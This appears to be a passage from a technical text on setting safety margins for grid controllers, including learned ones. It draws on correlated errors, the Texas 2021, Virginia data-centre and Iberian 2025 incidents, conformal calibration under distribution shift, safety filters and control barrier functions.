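With s = 0.8 MW and ρ = 0.3, σ rises from 4 to 11.5 MW. The 6.6 MW margin, meant to limit overloads to 5% of intervals, then results in overloads in 28% of them. Meeting the 5% target requires a margin of 18.8 MW.

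Even a correlation of 0.05 raises σ to 5.9 MW and the overload rate to 13%. An operator could easily miss a correlation this small, because an estimate for one pair of farms from 100 independent observations has a standard error of about 0.1.

Adding farms only partly helps. Independent errors mostly cancel out, so σ shrinks relative to total output as the number of farms grows. With a correlation of 0.3 between farms, however, σ never falls below about 55% of the value it would have if all the farms made the same error.

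The operator can record the error in the line flow instead of estimating 300 pairwise correlations, because the standard deviation of that error already reflects the correlations. This works as long as the same farms feed the line through the same network.

However, a standard deviation cannot describe errors that are independent on most days but move together on a few. Suppose that in 1% of intervals a weather front arrives early and raises the output of every farm by 0.6 MW, or 15 MW in total. This adds less than 0.01 to the correlation between any two farms, and σ rises only from 4 to 4.3 MW. A margin calculated from the new σ for a 0.1% target, assuming a normal distribution, still leads to overloads in 0.7% of intervals, nearly all of them during the fronts. The remedy is to treat the front as a separate event with its own probability and error distribution.

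### Generator failures in Texas in February 2021

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components that engineers had treated as independent. For example, if two backup generators each fail to start 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about 11 times as often.

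In February 2021, extreme cold caused failures of this kind across Texas and neighbouring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, counts 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start at 1,045 generating units. Freezing caused 44% of them, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell, caused another 21%.

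ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable for more than two days. It disconnected up to 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

Independent failures could not plausibly have produced an outage of this size. Suppose a grid has 500 units of 160 MW each, and each unit is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 8,000 MW is unavailable, with a standard deviation of about 1,070 MW. An outage of 34,000 MW would be 24 standard deviations above the average.

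The most severe scenario in ERCOT's seasonal assessment assumed 13,953 MW of outages, which ERCOT described as the 95th percentile. The two outage figures may not cover the same categories, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 20,000 MW. Even a correct 95th percentile does not show how much worse the remaining 5% of cases could be.

The assessment also considered low wind and extreme demand, but none of its scenarios combined both with extreme outages. FERC and NERC calculate that such a scenario would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW. This would have been a useful warning, although the shortfall is less than a fifth of the demand ERCOT had to disconnect.

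Deterministic limits also failed. Of the outages caused by freezing, 81% occurred at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, so an engineer who assumed that every unit would operate down to that limit would have badly underestimated the outages.

### Data centres in Virginia in July 2024

On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a short circuit on a 230 kV transmission line, which PJM places in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, automatic equipment at each end repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as designed. But data centres switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

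Much of this equipment followed the same rule, which switched a data centre to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it manually. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above nominal, neither of which was dangerous. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss, although it began with a single line fault, which the N-1 criterion covers.

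A larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia came loose and about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. Dominion's preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented alongside Wharton (2026), describe two waves of disconnections. First, 2,970 MW switched to backup power after repeated attempts to reconnect the line. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected about a minute later. The timing would fit the counting rule from 2024, but the findings do not identify it as the cause.

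Treating these data centres as independent loads in a probabilistic model would be a serious mistake. Planners can instead add the simultaneous loss of all nearby data centres to the list of contingencies. NERC recommends studies of how much load a fault could disconnect. Grid operators can also require data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips. The first mandatory US standards for such loads are due by the end of 2026, but Wharton does not expect a minimum requirement of this kind until 2027.

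Learned controllers could create a similar common cause. If an operator installs the same policy at 100 batteries, a situation that the policy handles badly could lead to the same wrong action at all of them. These errors would not cancel out as independent forecast errors do.

### Events missing from the record

Suppose a particular outage affects the 100 MW line in one of every 10,000 intervals, or about ten times a year. A record of 1,000 independent intervals has a 90% chance of not containing it. If the outage is absent, a margin calculated directly from the record is based on an outage probability of zero.

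An ambiguity set can still leave out errors that are missing from the record. Brock and colleagues point out that one widely used type, based like theirs on relative entropy, contains only distributions whose outcomes all appear in the record. Increasing its radius lets the probabilities of recorded errors vary more but never adds a new error. Their own set avoids this by measuring relative entropy in the opposite direction, but someone still has to specify the range of possible errors and model how an unrecorded outage would affect the network.

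Engineers can include an outage that has never happened in a contingency list, but only if they think of it. In 2024, the list did not include the data centres' shared response to voltage dips.

### Extreme-value methods

Extreme-value methods estimate the tail from the largest recorded errors instead of fitting one distribution to all of them. Under fairly general conditions, errors e above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which *GLASSO Model for Electric Load and Wind Power* uses for its heavy tails:

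P(e > u + y | e > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter β sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly the tail falls. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has ξ = 0.25, and a negative ξ means that errors have a maximum size. If a share p of all errors exceeds u, the margin is

m = u + (β/ξ)[(p/ε)^ξ − 1],

or u + β ln(p/ε) when ξ = 0.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 independent errors exceed 6.6 MW, and β is 2 MW. If ξ is 0, the margin is 14.4 MW for a 0.1% target and 23.7 MW for a target of one violation a year. If ξ is 0.25, the margins for the same targets are 19.9 and 66.7 MW. With only 50 large errors, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14, so the data may be compatible with both values.

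The method therefore gives the operator a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty than a normal fit does, but it cannot replace the missing data. It also assumes that future large errors will have the same causes as the recorded ones. A tail fitted to data from mild winters would not show how many power stations lose their gas supply in an extreme one.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can use importance sampling to estimate a small probability faster from a model they already have. They simulate errors from a different distribution, in which violations are common, and weight each violation to correct for the change. If error e has density f(e) in the model and g(e) in the simulation, a violation at e counts as f(e)/g(e) instead of 1.

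With normal errors on the 100 MW line, the 17.1 MW margin allows about one violation a year. Ordinary simulation needs about 10.5 million samples to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the engineers centre the simulated errors on 17.1 MW instead of zero, they need about 480.

However, the weights come from the assumed model. If the errors follow Student's t distribution instead, the line is overloaded about 200 times a year, but the calculation still gives one overload a year with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling reduces computing time but does not correct errors in the model.

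With many uncertain inputs, engineers also have to know which combinations lead to violations. If they overlook one, the estimated probability of a violation is usually too low, even though it can look precise.

*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (Chertkov, 2026) uses exponentially weighted simulations of a 118-bus network after a severe loss of load to estimate a lower limit on the cost of the best possible controller, which shows how much an existing controller could still improve. The estimate tends to be too high, which is unsafe for a lower limit, and this bias grows when a few simulated paths carry most of the weight. Chertkov derives a bound that allows for the finite sample, but finds it too loose to be informative at practical settings.

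### How many trials it takes

An operator might instead run the controller and count violations. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound. For large n it is approximately

p ≤ 3/n.

Showing that violations occur in at most one in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. Those trials would take 104 days if each five-minute interval were independent, but 82 years if only whole days are. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, or 130 years of daily trials.

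The controller also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation probability is exactly one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation. For a 50% chance, the true probability has to be about one in 43,000.

These figures also apply to deterministic margins. An operator who uses a fixed band and claims that overloads happen less than once in 10,000 days needs the same evidence. A deterministic margin's guarantee doesn't require this evidence, but only because it assumes certain conditions, and experience alone cannot show that those conditions will hold that reliably either.

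### What a simulator can add

A simulator can run 30,000 days quickly and include outages that no operator would deliberately cause on a real network. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated network. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something important, and that if it does, the true violation probability is one in 100. That alone adds one in 10,000 to the overall probability, which is as much as the entire target, and more runs of the same simulator do not reduce it.

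Simulation is more useful for estimating what happens after a given event than how often the event occurs. The overall violation probability is

P(violation) = Σ P(c) · P(violation | c),

where the sum runs over separate conditions c, such as normal weather and extreme cold. A good simulator can estimate the second factor, but P(c) has to come from records or expert judgment. FERC and NERC count four cold-weather events in ten years that threatened the reliability of US grids. Even if such events are independent and their frequency is constant, four events are compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about one and ten per decade.

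The second factor is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how equipment responds. Before July 2024, engineers could have simulated the Virginia line fault any number of times without finding a loss of load if their model lacked the data centres' counting rule. One run with the rule included would have revealed the problem. Engineers could then have tested a longer delay between reconnection attempts, which the line's equipment made in pairs, one from each end. With more than a minute between pairs, no data centre would have counted three dips within a minute, but the line would have stayed out of service longer after a temporary fault.

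## Distributions that change over time or with the controller

Even a very long record of errors gives the wrong margin if the system has since changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the distribution during operation. The controller itself causes some of these shifts.

### Why past errors stop being representative

The distribution can change regardless of what the controller does, because owners connect new equipment, wind and demand vary with the seasons, and operators switch lines in and out. If five more wind farms like the existing 25 connect to the 100 MW line, σ rises from 4 to 4.4 MW. Overloads then occur in 6.7% of intervals instead of 5% with the 6.6 MW margin, and in 0.24% instead of 0.1% with the 12.4 MW margin.

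A new policy can also take the system into states that the old policy avoided. If the old policy never charged the battery at more than 15 MW, its record contains no errors from larger commands, and more data from the same policy would not add any. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A quantity x has to stay above zero, and the model predicts that a positive command raises x when such a command actually lowers it.

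The old policy in this example always sent a negative command, so x rose and never reached the limit. Its recorded errors give a margin r that looks valid. At x = 0, a new controller that relies on the model and this margin sends a positive command of at least r. This command pushes x through the limit, and a wider margin would make the command larger.

An optimiser causes a subtler problem because it tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose it can relieve the line in ten equally effective ways, and the model's error for each has a standard deviation of 3 MW, independently of the others. The error averages zero over all ten, but the optimiser picks the option with the lowest predicted flow, whose actual flow is on average 4.6 MW higher than predicted. Combining the model error with the 4 MW forecast error gives a margin of 8.2 MW for a 5% overload risk, but with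 that margin the line is overloaded in about 20% of intervals.

Other controllers and customers may react as well. Relieving a congested export line tends to raise the local price of power. If the owner of a second battery notices the higher price and discharges whenever the controller's battery charges, another 5 MW may flow onto the line. A 6.6 MW margin then leaves 1.6 MW for forecast errors, and the line is overloaded in about 35% of those intervals. Data collected before the controller was installed would not include this reaction.

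### How far a shift can raise the violation rate

The total variation distance τ between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

τ = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If P describes the calibration data and Q describes operation, an overload is one such event, so

Q(overload) ≤ P(overload) + τ.

A shift of 0.01 can therefore raise a violation rate from 5% to as much as 6%, which few operators would notice. The same shift can raise a rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the target. A controller designed to allow an overload in one five-minute interval a year could cause overloads in more than 1,000.

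The bound is exact for some shifts. If a new condition occurs in 1% of intervals and always overloads the line, τ is 0.01 and the violation rate rises by almost one percentage point. For other shifts, such as the five additional wind farms, the bound is much too pessimistic. With those farms τ is 0.044, so the bound allows violation rates of 9.4% and 4.5%, but the actual rates are 6.7% and 0.24%.

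An operator who knows τ can allow for it by calibrating to ε − τ instead of ε. With a 5% target and τ = 0.01, this means calibrating to 4%, which raises the margin from 6.6 to 7.0 MW. With a 0.1% target, this fails once τ reaches 0.001.

In practice, the operator rarely knows τ, because a rare new condition may take a long time to appear in the data.

Small shifts also add up if the limit applies to a whole day. Suppose the behaviour in each five-minute interval, given everything that happened before it, shifts by up to 0.001. Over 288 intervals, the distribution of whole days can then shift by up to 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or 0.25. After such a change, the operator could learn very little from a chance constraint on the day's total number of overloads.

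### Weighted calibration

If the operator knows which conditions have become more common, the old data may still be usable. Weighted conformal prediction gives each recorded error a weight

w = (probability of its conditions in operation) / (their probability in the record),

and takes the margin from the weighted ranking of the errors. In the earlier example, 10% of intervals were windy, and a 6.2 MW margin gave a 5% violation rate overall. If the windy share rises to 30% in winter, the same margin gives 8.7%. Each windy error now gets a weight of 3 and each calm error a weight of 0.78, and with enough data the method raises the margin to about 8.2 MW.

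Weighting makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 100 recorded errors give about as precise an estimate as 69 unweighted ones. If a condition never occurred in the record, there are no errors to weight more heavily. The method also assumes that the distribution of errors within each condition has stayed the same, so it can correct for an increase in windy hours but not for a change in a battery's effect.

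Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertain to Safe*, build such weights into a learned controller. They first train a diffusion model, a type of neural network, on past data to generate sequences of control commands and predict the system's response. They then compare predicted and actual safety scores on held-out data, giving more weight to errors on sequences that the model now tends to generate. They use these weighted errors to set an interval around the predicted safety score, and train the model further to keep that interval within the safety limit.

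Hu and colleagues tested their controller on a one-dimensional equation for fluid motion, a two-dimensional fluid and a nuclear fusion problem, and report that it was the only one to meet every safety constraint. Because of the fusion task, this study is the closest in this section to a physical plant. However, the user has to estimate the ratio of two probability densities to compute the weights. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that errors in this ratio can reduce the interval's coverage.

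### Adaptive margins

Adaptive conformal methods need no model of the shift. They change the margin in response to what happens. A simple version for the 100 MW line is

m_{t+1} = m_t + η(v_t − ε),

where v_t is 1 if the error in interval t exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With η = 1 MW and ε = 5%, each violation raises the margin by 0.95 MW and each interval without one lowers it by 0.05 MW. Gupta and colleagues adjusted their penalty weights in the same way during training, whereas here the adjustment continues in operation.

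Adding up the changes over T intervals shows why the average comes out right. The number of violations minus εT equals the total change in the margin divided by η. If no error can exceed 60 MW, the margin never rises above about 61 MW. Even if the operator stops it from falling below zero, the violation rate therefore satisfies

average violation rate ≤ ε + 61/T.

The bound holds for any sequence of errors up to 60 MW, whatever their distribution. Over a year of five-minute intervals, it allows the rate to exceed 5% by at most 0.06 percentage points, but over a single day it allows an excess of 21 points. At a 0.1% target, it allows a rate of 0.8% over a month.

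The result concerns a long-run average, not the probability of a violation in a particular hour. A useless rule could achieve the same average if it were designed to set a 60 MW margin in 19 of every 20 intervals and overload the line in the other. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, note this limitation in an adaptive method for robots.

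The delay matters most when the weather changes quickly. Suppose the margin has settled at 5.4 MW in calm weather and strong wind then raises the required margin to 13.2 MW. With steps of 0.95 MW, the line has to exceed its margin at least nine times before the margin is wide enough. With η = 5 MW, two violations are enough, but the margin jumps by 4.75 MW after every violation, including those due to chance. Calculating σ from the forecast avoids most of this delay, and the adaptive rule can correct the remaining errors.

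### Limiting how much each update changes

When the controller causes the shift, its designers can reduce the shift by limiting how much the controller changes at once. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for a car driving near a pedestrian. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so the prediction error depends on the car's plan. The plan in turn depends on the safety distance, which is based on the prediction error.

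The algorithm starts with a safety distance wide enough to be safe under the first plan. The car drives with this plan many times, and conformal prediction gives a new bound q on the pedestrian's deviation from the predicted path. Before changing the plan, the algorithm calculates the largest amount M by which the change could increase that deviation. The next safety distance is q + M, and the cycle repeats.

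Cherenson and Panagou give a short derivation of adversarially robust conformal prediction. If an update can raise each error by at most M, any error that was at most q before the update is at most q + M afterwards. The probability that an error exceeds q + M after the update is therefore no higher than the probability that it exceeded q before.

The same procedure works for the 100 MW line. Suppose the controller starts with a 20 MW margin, and the errors recorded under this policy call for only 8 MW. Reducing the margin by 1 MW changes the charging command by 1.25 MW. If the battery's true effect lies between 0.6 and 0.8, this changes the flow error by at most 0.25 MW. The next margin m′ must therefore satisfy

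m′ ≥ 8 + 0.25(20 − m′),

so it can fall to 10.4 MW, but not directly to 8 MW. If the new errors again call for 8 MW, the following margins are 8.5 and 8.1 MW. The controller gets most of the benefit in two updates, and each new margin is valid before the controller uses it.

The guarantee depends on M, and setting M requires a bound on how strongly the environment can react. The 2025 paper assumes known limits on how fast each part of the system responds to changes in the others. For the second battery on the 100 MW line, the operator would have to know the battery's maximum power and how its owner might use it. The operator cannot get this bound from data on the current policy alone.

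Each update also needs a lot of data. The 2025 paper calibrates to a stricter probability than the target,

ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 1%, a 5% target needs more than 921 runs and a 0.1% target about 2.3 million. Cherenson and Panagou instead use the exact binomial distribution, which reduces the minimum to 90 and 4,603 runs. If each run is a day of grid operation, that is three months or almost 13 years for every update.

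In their 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the approach to controllers that use a learned model of a system to restrict how fast it may move towards its safety limit. They calibrate on the largest model error in each run, derive how much this error can grow after a policy update, and analyse when the repeated updates converge. The 2025 paper reports tests of its method on the car and pedestrian and on a quadcopter. Cherenson and Panagou test theirs on teams of robots that carry a load together, hold a formation and track a target.

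### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more often a new policy may take any action than an existing safe policy did. Write π₀ for the safe policy, π for the new one and β for the largest permitted ratio of their action probabilities. The expected loss of the new policy is then

E_π[loss] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · loss] ≤ β · E_π₀[loss].

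If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, both sides of the inequality are violation probabilities. If the safe policy violates a limit in 0.1% of intervals, the new policy violates it in at most 0.2% when β = 2. A bound based only on total variation would allow far more violations, because the total variation distance between the two policies could be as large as 0.5. The cap keeps small probabilities small because the new policy cannot take an action that the safe policy never took.

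For example, suppose that on windy days the safe policy charges the battery at 15 MW in 80% of intervals, at 20 MW in 18% and at 30 MW in 2%. A new policy trained to lower costs might charge at 30 MW most of the time. With β = 5, it can charge at 30 MW in at most 10% of intervals.

The simple bound above is often too conservative, so Prinster and colleagues use data from the safe policy to find a suitable β. They estimate a new policy's risk before deploying it by multiplying each recorded loss by the ratio π/π₀. They point out that estimating the risk of many candidate policies and deploying the least conservative one that appears safe favours candidates whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

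A policy that violates a limit in 8% of intervals has an 18% chance of passing a 5% check on 100 independent intervals. If the designers check 20 such policies on separate data, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass. Conformal policy control instead starts near the safe policy and raises β step by step, adjusting each estimate for the finite sample. It stops before the first candidate whose adjusted estimate exceeds the target, so it never reaches more aggressive policies that might pass by chance.

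In operation, the controller draws actions and accepts or rejects them at random so that the accepted ones follow the capped policy. The guarantee applies to the average loss and assumes that the environment has not changed. It therefore covers shifts caused by the controller's own choice of actions, but not those caused by a new wind farm, a switched line or a customer who reacts to the new policy.

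Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule design task, moderate risk control sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. Applying the method to a power network would require a safe policy with some randomness. Many existing controllers always send the same command in the same state, so every other command has zero probability and no finite β permits it. An operator would first have to vary the commands deliberately, within limits already known to be safe.

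### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The case is relevant because equipment did not respond to rising voltage as grid operation required, although the official investigation did not identify learned controllers as a cause.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a 49-member expert panel that included representatives of grid operators and regulators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's final report of March 2026 attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

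Voltage control depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Shortly before the blackout, too little reactive power was being absorbed in the Spanish grid. The expert panel's presentation of its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes how three kinds of equipment fell short.

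Many wind and solar plants operated with a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power proportional to their active power regardless of voltage. If such a plant absorbs 0.2 Mvar per megawatt, cutting its output from 500 to 300 MW also cuts its absorption from 100 to 60 Mvar. This raises the voltage, whereas a plant that controlled voltage would absorb more reactive power to limit the rise.

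Conventional power stations were supposed to follow a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not, although the panel notes that they may have had exemptions. The rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and missing the target had no economic consequence. A plant could comply and still miss its reference value for six hours every day, including when the grid most needed support, so the rule gave operators little assurance about any particular minute.

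Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped more. But operators had to connect them manually and had disconnected some when voltage was low during earlier oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was not enough time to connect the rest.

The Spanish and French operators had damped the oscillations with agreed measures that also moved the grid closer to its voltage limit. The voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range. A margin based on data from before these measures would not have reflected the grid's state after them.

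The first large disconnection, of 355 MW near Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. Each loss removed reactive power absorption and raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect. Many of the generators' protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse, because it corrects a lack of generation, not an excess of voltage.

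Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) describes the day of the blackout as a typical spring day, with wind and solar output within the range of previous days. A check that only compared the forecast with past forecasts would not have detected anything unusual. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, concludes that conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable.

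Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that expected and actual reactive power had repeatedly differed before the day of the blackout, which might have served as a warning. But pv magazine reports that operators could not monitor the gap in real time. A learned controller trained in a simulator where generators followed the grid rules would have acted as if the real generators did too. One trained on measurements could have learned how the generators actually behaved, but only if the data included their reactive power.

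The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), gave a different emphasis in June 2025, stating that enough plants had been connected to control the voltage but that certain plants had not provided the control the rules required. The operator has an obvious interest in this account. But even if it is right, the number of connected plants was a poor measure of the margin, because a plant that does not respond adds nothing to the margin.

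### A simulation of a grid with many AI users

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, simulated how a grid might perform as more of its participants adopt AI. It used a game between power generators and companies that buy power for groups of customers. The generators and buyers share a penalty when supply and demand do not match.

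In each round, one randomly selected participant may change how much it generates or consumes. It chooses at random but is more likely to pick actions that bring it a higher payoff. In the main experiment, participants with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one. The number of AI users ranged from one to twelve on each side of the market, and each setting had 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds.

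With few AI users, the overall payoff rose steadily towards its maximum, which was close to zero on the model's scale. As the number of AI users increased, the payoff rose faster, but more runs later fell towards a much worse equilibrium at about −4.5 million and tended to stay there. The working paper is inconsistent about how many AI users it takes for this to begin, because it first describes one stable case as having three on each side and later as having six.

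The researchers attribute the decline to rare bad decisions. A participant with a narrow range of options can make only a small mistake, which the next participant can usually correct. A participant with the full range can suddenly change its output or demand so much that the others cannot compensate. When the researchers restricted AI users to actions close to their current ones, the runs settled at about −970,000. This was worse than the average of about −15,000 with very few AI users, but much better than the bad equilibrium.

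The way participants choose explains part of the result. If each inferior action is 0.25% as likely as the best one, the total chance of a mistake is about 1% with four inferior actions and about 20% with 100. A real optimiser does not usually pick inferior actions at random, so more options would not necessarily make it less reliable. The other three uses of AI in the study did not cause a similar decline. They helped participants decide more often, stay connected more reliably, or choose the best action more reliably.

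The evidence is weak because the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they based theirs, the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the simulation includes no overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND wrote in a popular article that participants without AI struggled to understand the AI users' moves, but the model does not include this difficulty. Its participants differ only in how many actions they can consider.

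The simulation still illustrates a plausible risk for calibrated margins. Data from a grid with three AI users may not describe a grid with twelve, even if each uses the same software. Limiting how far any participant can move at once reduces this risk but also lowers performance somewhat, as the limits on policy updates do.

### Whether deterministic margins fare better

When the error distribution changes, a fixed margin chosen as a round number protects no better than one of the same size calculated from a probability. After the five new wind farms connect, a 10 MW margin of either kind allows overloads in 1.1% of intervals instead of 0.6%. With the calculated margin, the operator has also stated a rate of 0.6%, which is now false.

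A worst-case margin does better as long as the change stays inside its uncertainty set. The 60 MW margin still works if errors at the 25 farms start to coincide more often. But it depends just as much on a correct model of the response. If the engineers allow for a battery effect between 0.6 and 0.8 and switching a line reduces it to 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds.

Spain's 400 kV grid had a deterministic voltage limit of 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. The panel lists as one cause of the blackout the small gap between Spain's limit and the voltage at which generators disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. This supports wider margins only if the equipment that provides them responds to voltage.

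The conditions behind a deterministic margin are easy to list and check separately. An engineer can find out whether a reactor is connected, whether a plant controls voltage, and at what voltage its protection disconnects it, so an operator can discover that a condition is false without waiting for a violation. Engineers can make the same checks for a probabilistic margin, but they cannot tell from a single figure such as 0.1% which conditions to check.

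A stated probability has a different advantage, which is that an operator can check it against the number of violations. If the 100 MW line is always loaded up to its tightened limit, a 0.1% target means about 0.6 overloads in two days. After a shift that raises the rate to 1.1%, there would be about six. If errors are independent and the rate were still 0.1%, six or more would occur in only about one in 30,000 two-day periods, so the operator would have good reason to widen the margin. At a target of one overload a year, this check is far too slow. A tripled rate would produce only three overloads on average in the first year, and there is an 8% chance of seeing at least that many with no shift.

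## Run-time filters and fixed limits around a probabilistic margin

Operators can rarely verify very small violation probabilities, so many designs set a probabilistic margin that the system may cross fairly often, inside a fixed limit that it should never cross. Simple equipment enforces the fixed limit from measurements, without relying on the forecast, the learned model or the policy.

On the 100 MW line, suppose the wind farms automatically cut their output whenever the measured flow exceeds 98 MW. The last 2 MW cover the meter's error and the seconds the farms take to respond. The controller plans with a 5% chance constraint on reaching 98 MW, so with normal errors and σ = 4 MW it may plan for a flow of up to 91.4 MW. If it always plans for this flow, the farms cut their output in 5% of intervals and lose 0.08 MW on average over all intervals. To reduce these cuts to one interval a year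 by planning alone, the controller would need a margin of 17.1 MW below 98 MW, which gives up another 10.5 MW in every interval.

Crossing the inner margin wastes some wind energy but does not overheat the line, so the operator can choose ε by comparing prices. The penalty formula used earlier for training gives 5% as the best choice if a megawatt-hour cut at short notice costs 20 times as much as one given up in advance.

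### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment and checks every action before it takes effect. Suppose the forecast flow is 102 MW and the policy proposes to charge the battery at 10 MW. The filter predicts the result, which is 102 − 0.8 × 10 = 94 MW, and compares it with the tightened limit of 91.4 MW. The action fails the test, so the filter looks for the closest command u that passes:

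minimise (u − 10)² subject to 102 − 0.8u ≤ 91.4.

The solution is 13.25 MW. If the battery can take only 8 MW, no charging command passes, and the filter needs a fallback, such as charging at 8 MW and curtailing 4.2 MW of wind.

*Data-Driven Constrained Control for Power Systems* (Tabas, 2024) distinguishes three ways to keep unsafe actions from reaching the equipment. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for one from a backup controller, but verifying that the backup is a good choice is hard. Projection finds the nearest safe action, as in the example, but takes computing time in every interval. Masking changes the policy so that it can only produce safe actions.

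Masking is simple for one battery. If safe commands range from 13.25 to 30 MW and the neural network returns a number v between −1 and 1, the command can be 21.625 + 8.375v MW. Tabas uses a similar formula for many actions at once. Because the formula is differentiable, training can take it into account, but the designers need a model that gives the safe range.

Tabas compared this design with a penalty-trained policy on a nine-bus network. The penalties eventually made that policy safe in training, but it broke limits in a later test. The masked policy stayed within those limits from the same starting point and under the same disturbances. This is a single example, but it shows that a policy that is safe in training can still be unsafe afterward.

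### Control barrier functions

An action can be safe in the next interval and still leave no safe action for the one after. A control barrier function prevents this by limiting how fast the system may approach its boundary. The function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and every action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For the battery, let h be the free storage capacity in megawatt-hours. Charging at u megawatts reduces h by u megawatt-hours per hour, so the condition is u ≤ αh. With α = 2 per hour, the battery may charge at up to 20 MW when it has 10 MWh free, at up to 8 MW when it has 4 MWh free, and not at all when it is full. A larger α lets the battery charge fast for longer, but charging must then slow more sharply. If the battery could take in up to 2 MW more than commanded, adding a worst-case margin changes the condition to u ≤ αh − 2.

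Voltage and frequency are harder to control because a command reaches them through several pieces of equipment. A new voltage setting changes the state of a generator's controller, which then changes the generator's magnetic field and finally the voltage. At first, dh/dt therefore doesn't depend on the command at all. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, solve this by applying the condition repeatedly:

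ψ₁ = dh/dt + α₁h, ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂ψ₁, and so on,

until the command appears. This takes three steps for frequency and four or five for voltage in their models. Their filter then finds the command closest to the original one that satisfies all the conditions.

Such a command does not always exist. Albustami and colleagues test each condition by setting every actuator to its most helpful value. If the condition still fails, no command can satisfy it. The filter then allows a violation but penalizes it, and they derive a bound on how far the system can exceed its limit.

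They simulated the filter on a four-generator network and on the 39-bus New England system. The table gives the largest deviations, calculated from the barrier values they report.

| Test | Permitted deviation | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four generators, load rises 5% | 5% of voltage | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Four generators, one trips | 0.5 Hz | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39 buses, load rises 15% | 5% of voltage | 16% | 8% |
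| 39 buses, load rises 20% | 5% of voltage | Collapse after 2.6 s | 9% |

The filter reduced every deviation and prevented a collapse, but it kept the system within its limits in only one of these four tests. That one success needs some caution, because in another test with the same load increase, the voltage stayed within its band without the filter. In the other three tests, the actuators were too weak for the disturbance, and a filter cannot add actuator capacity.

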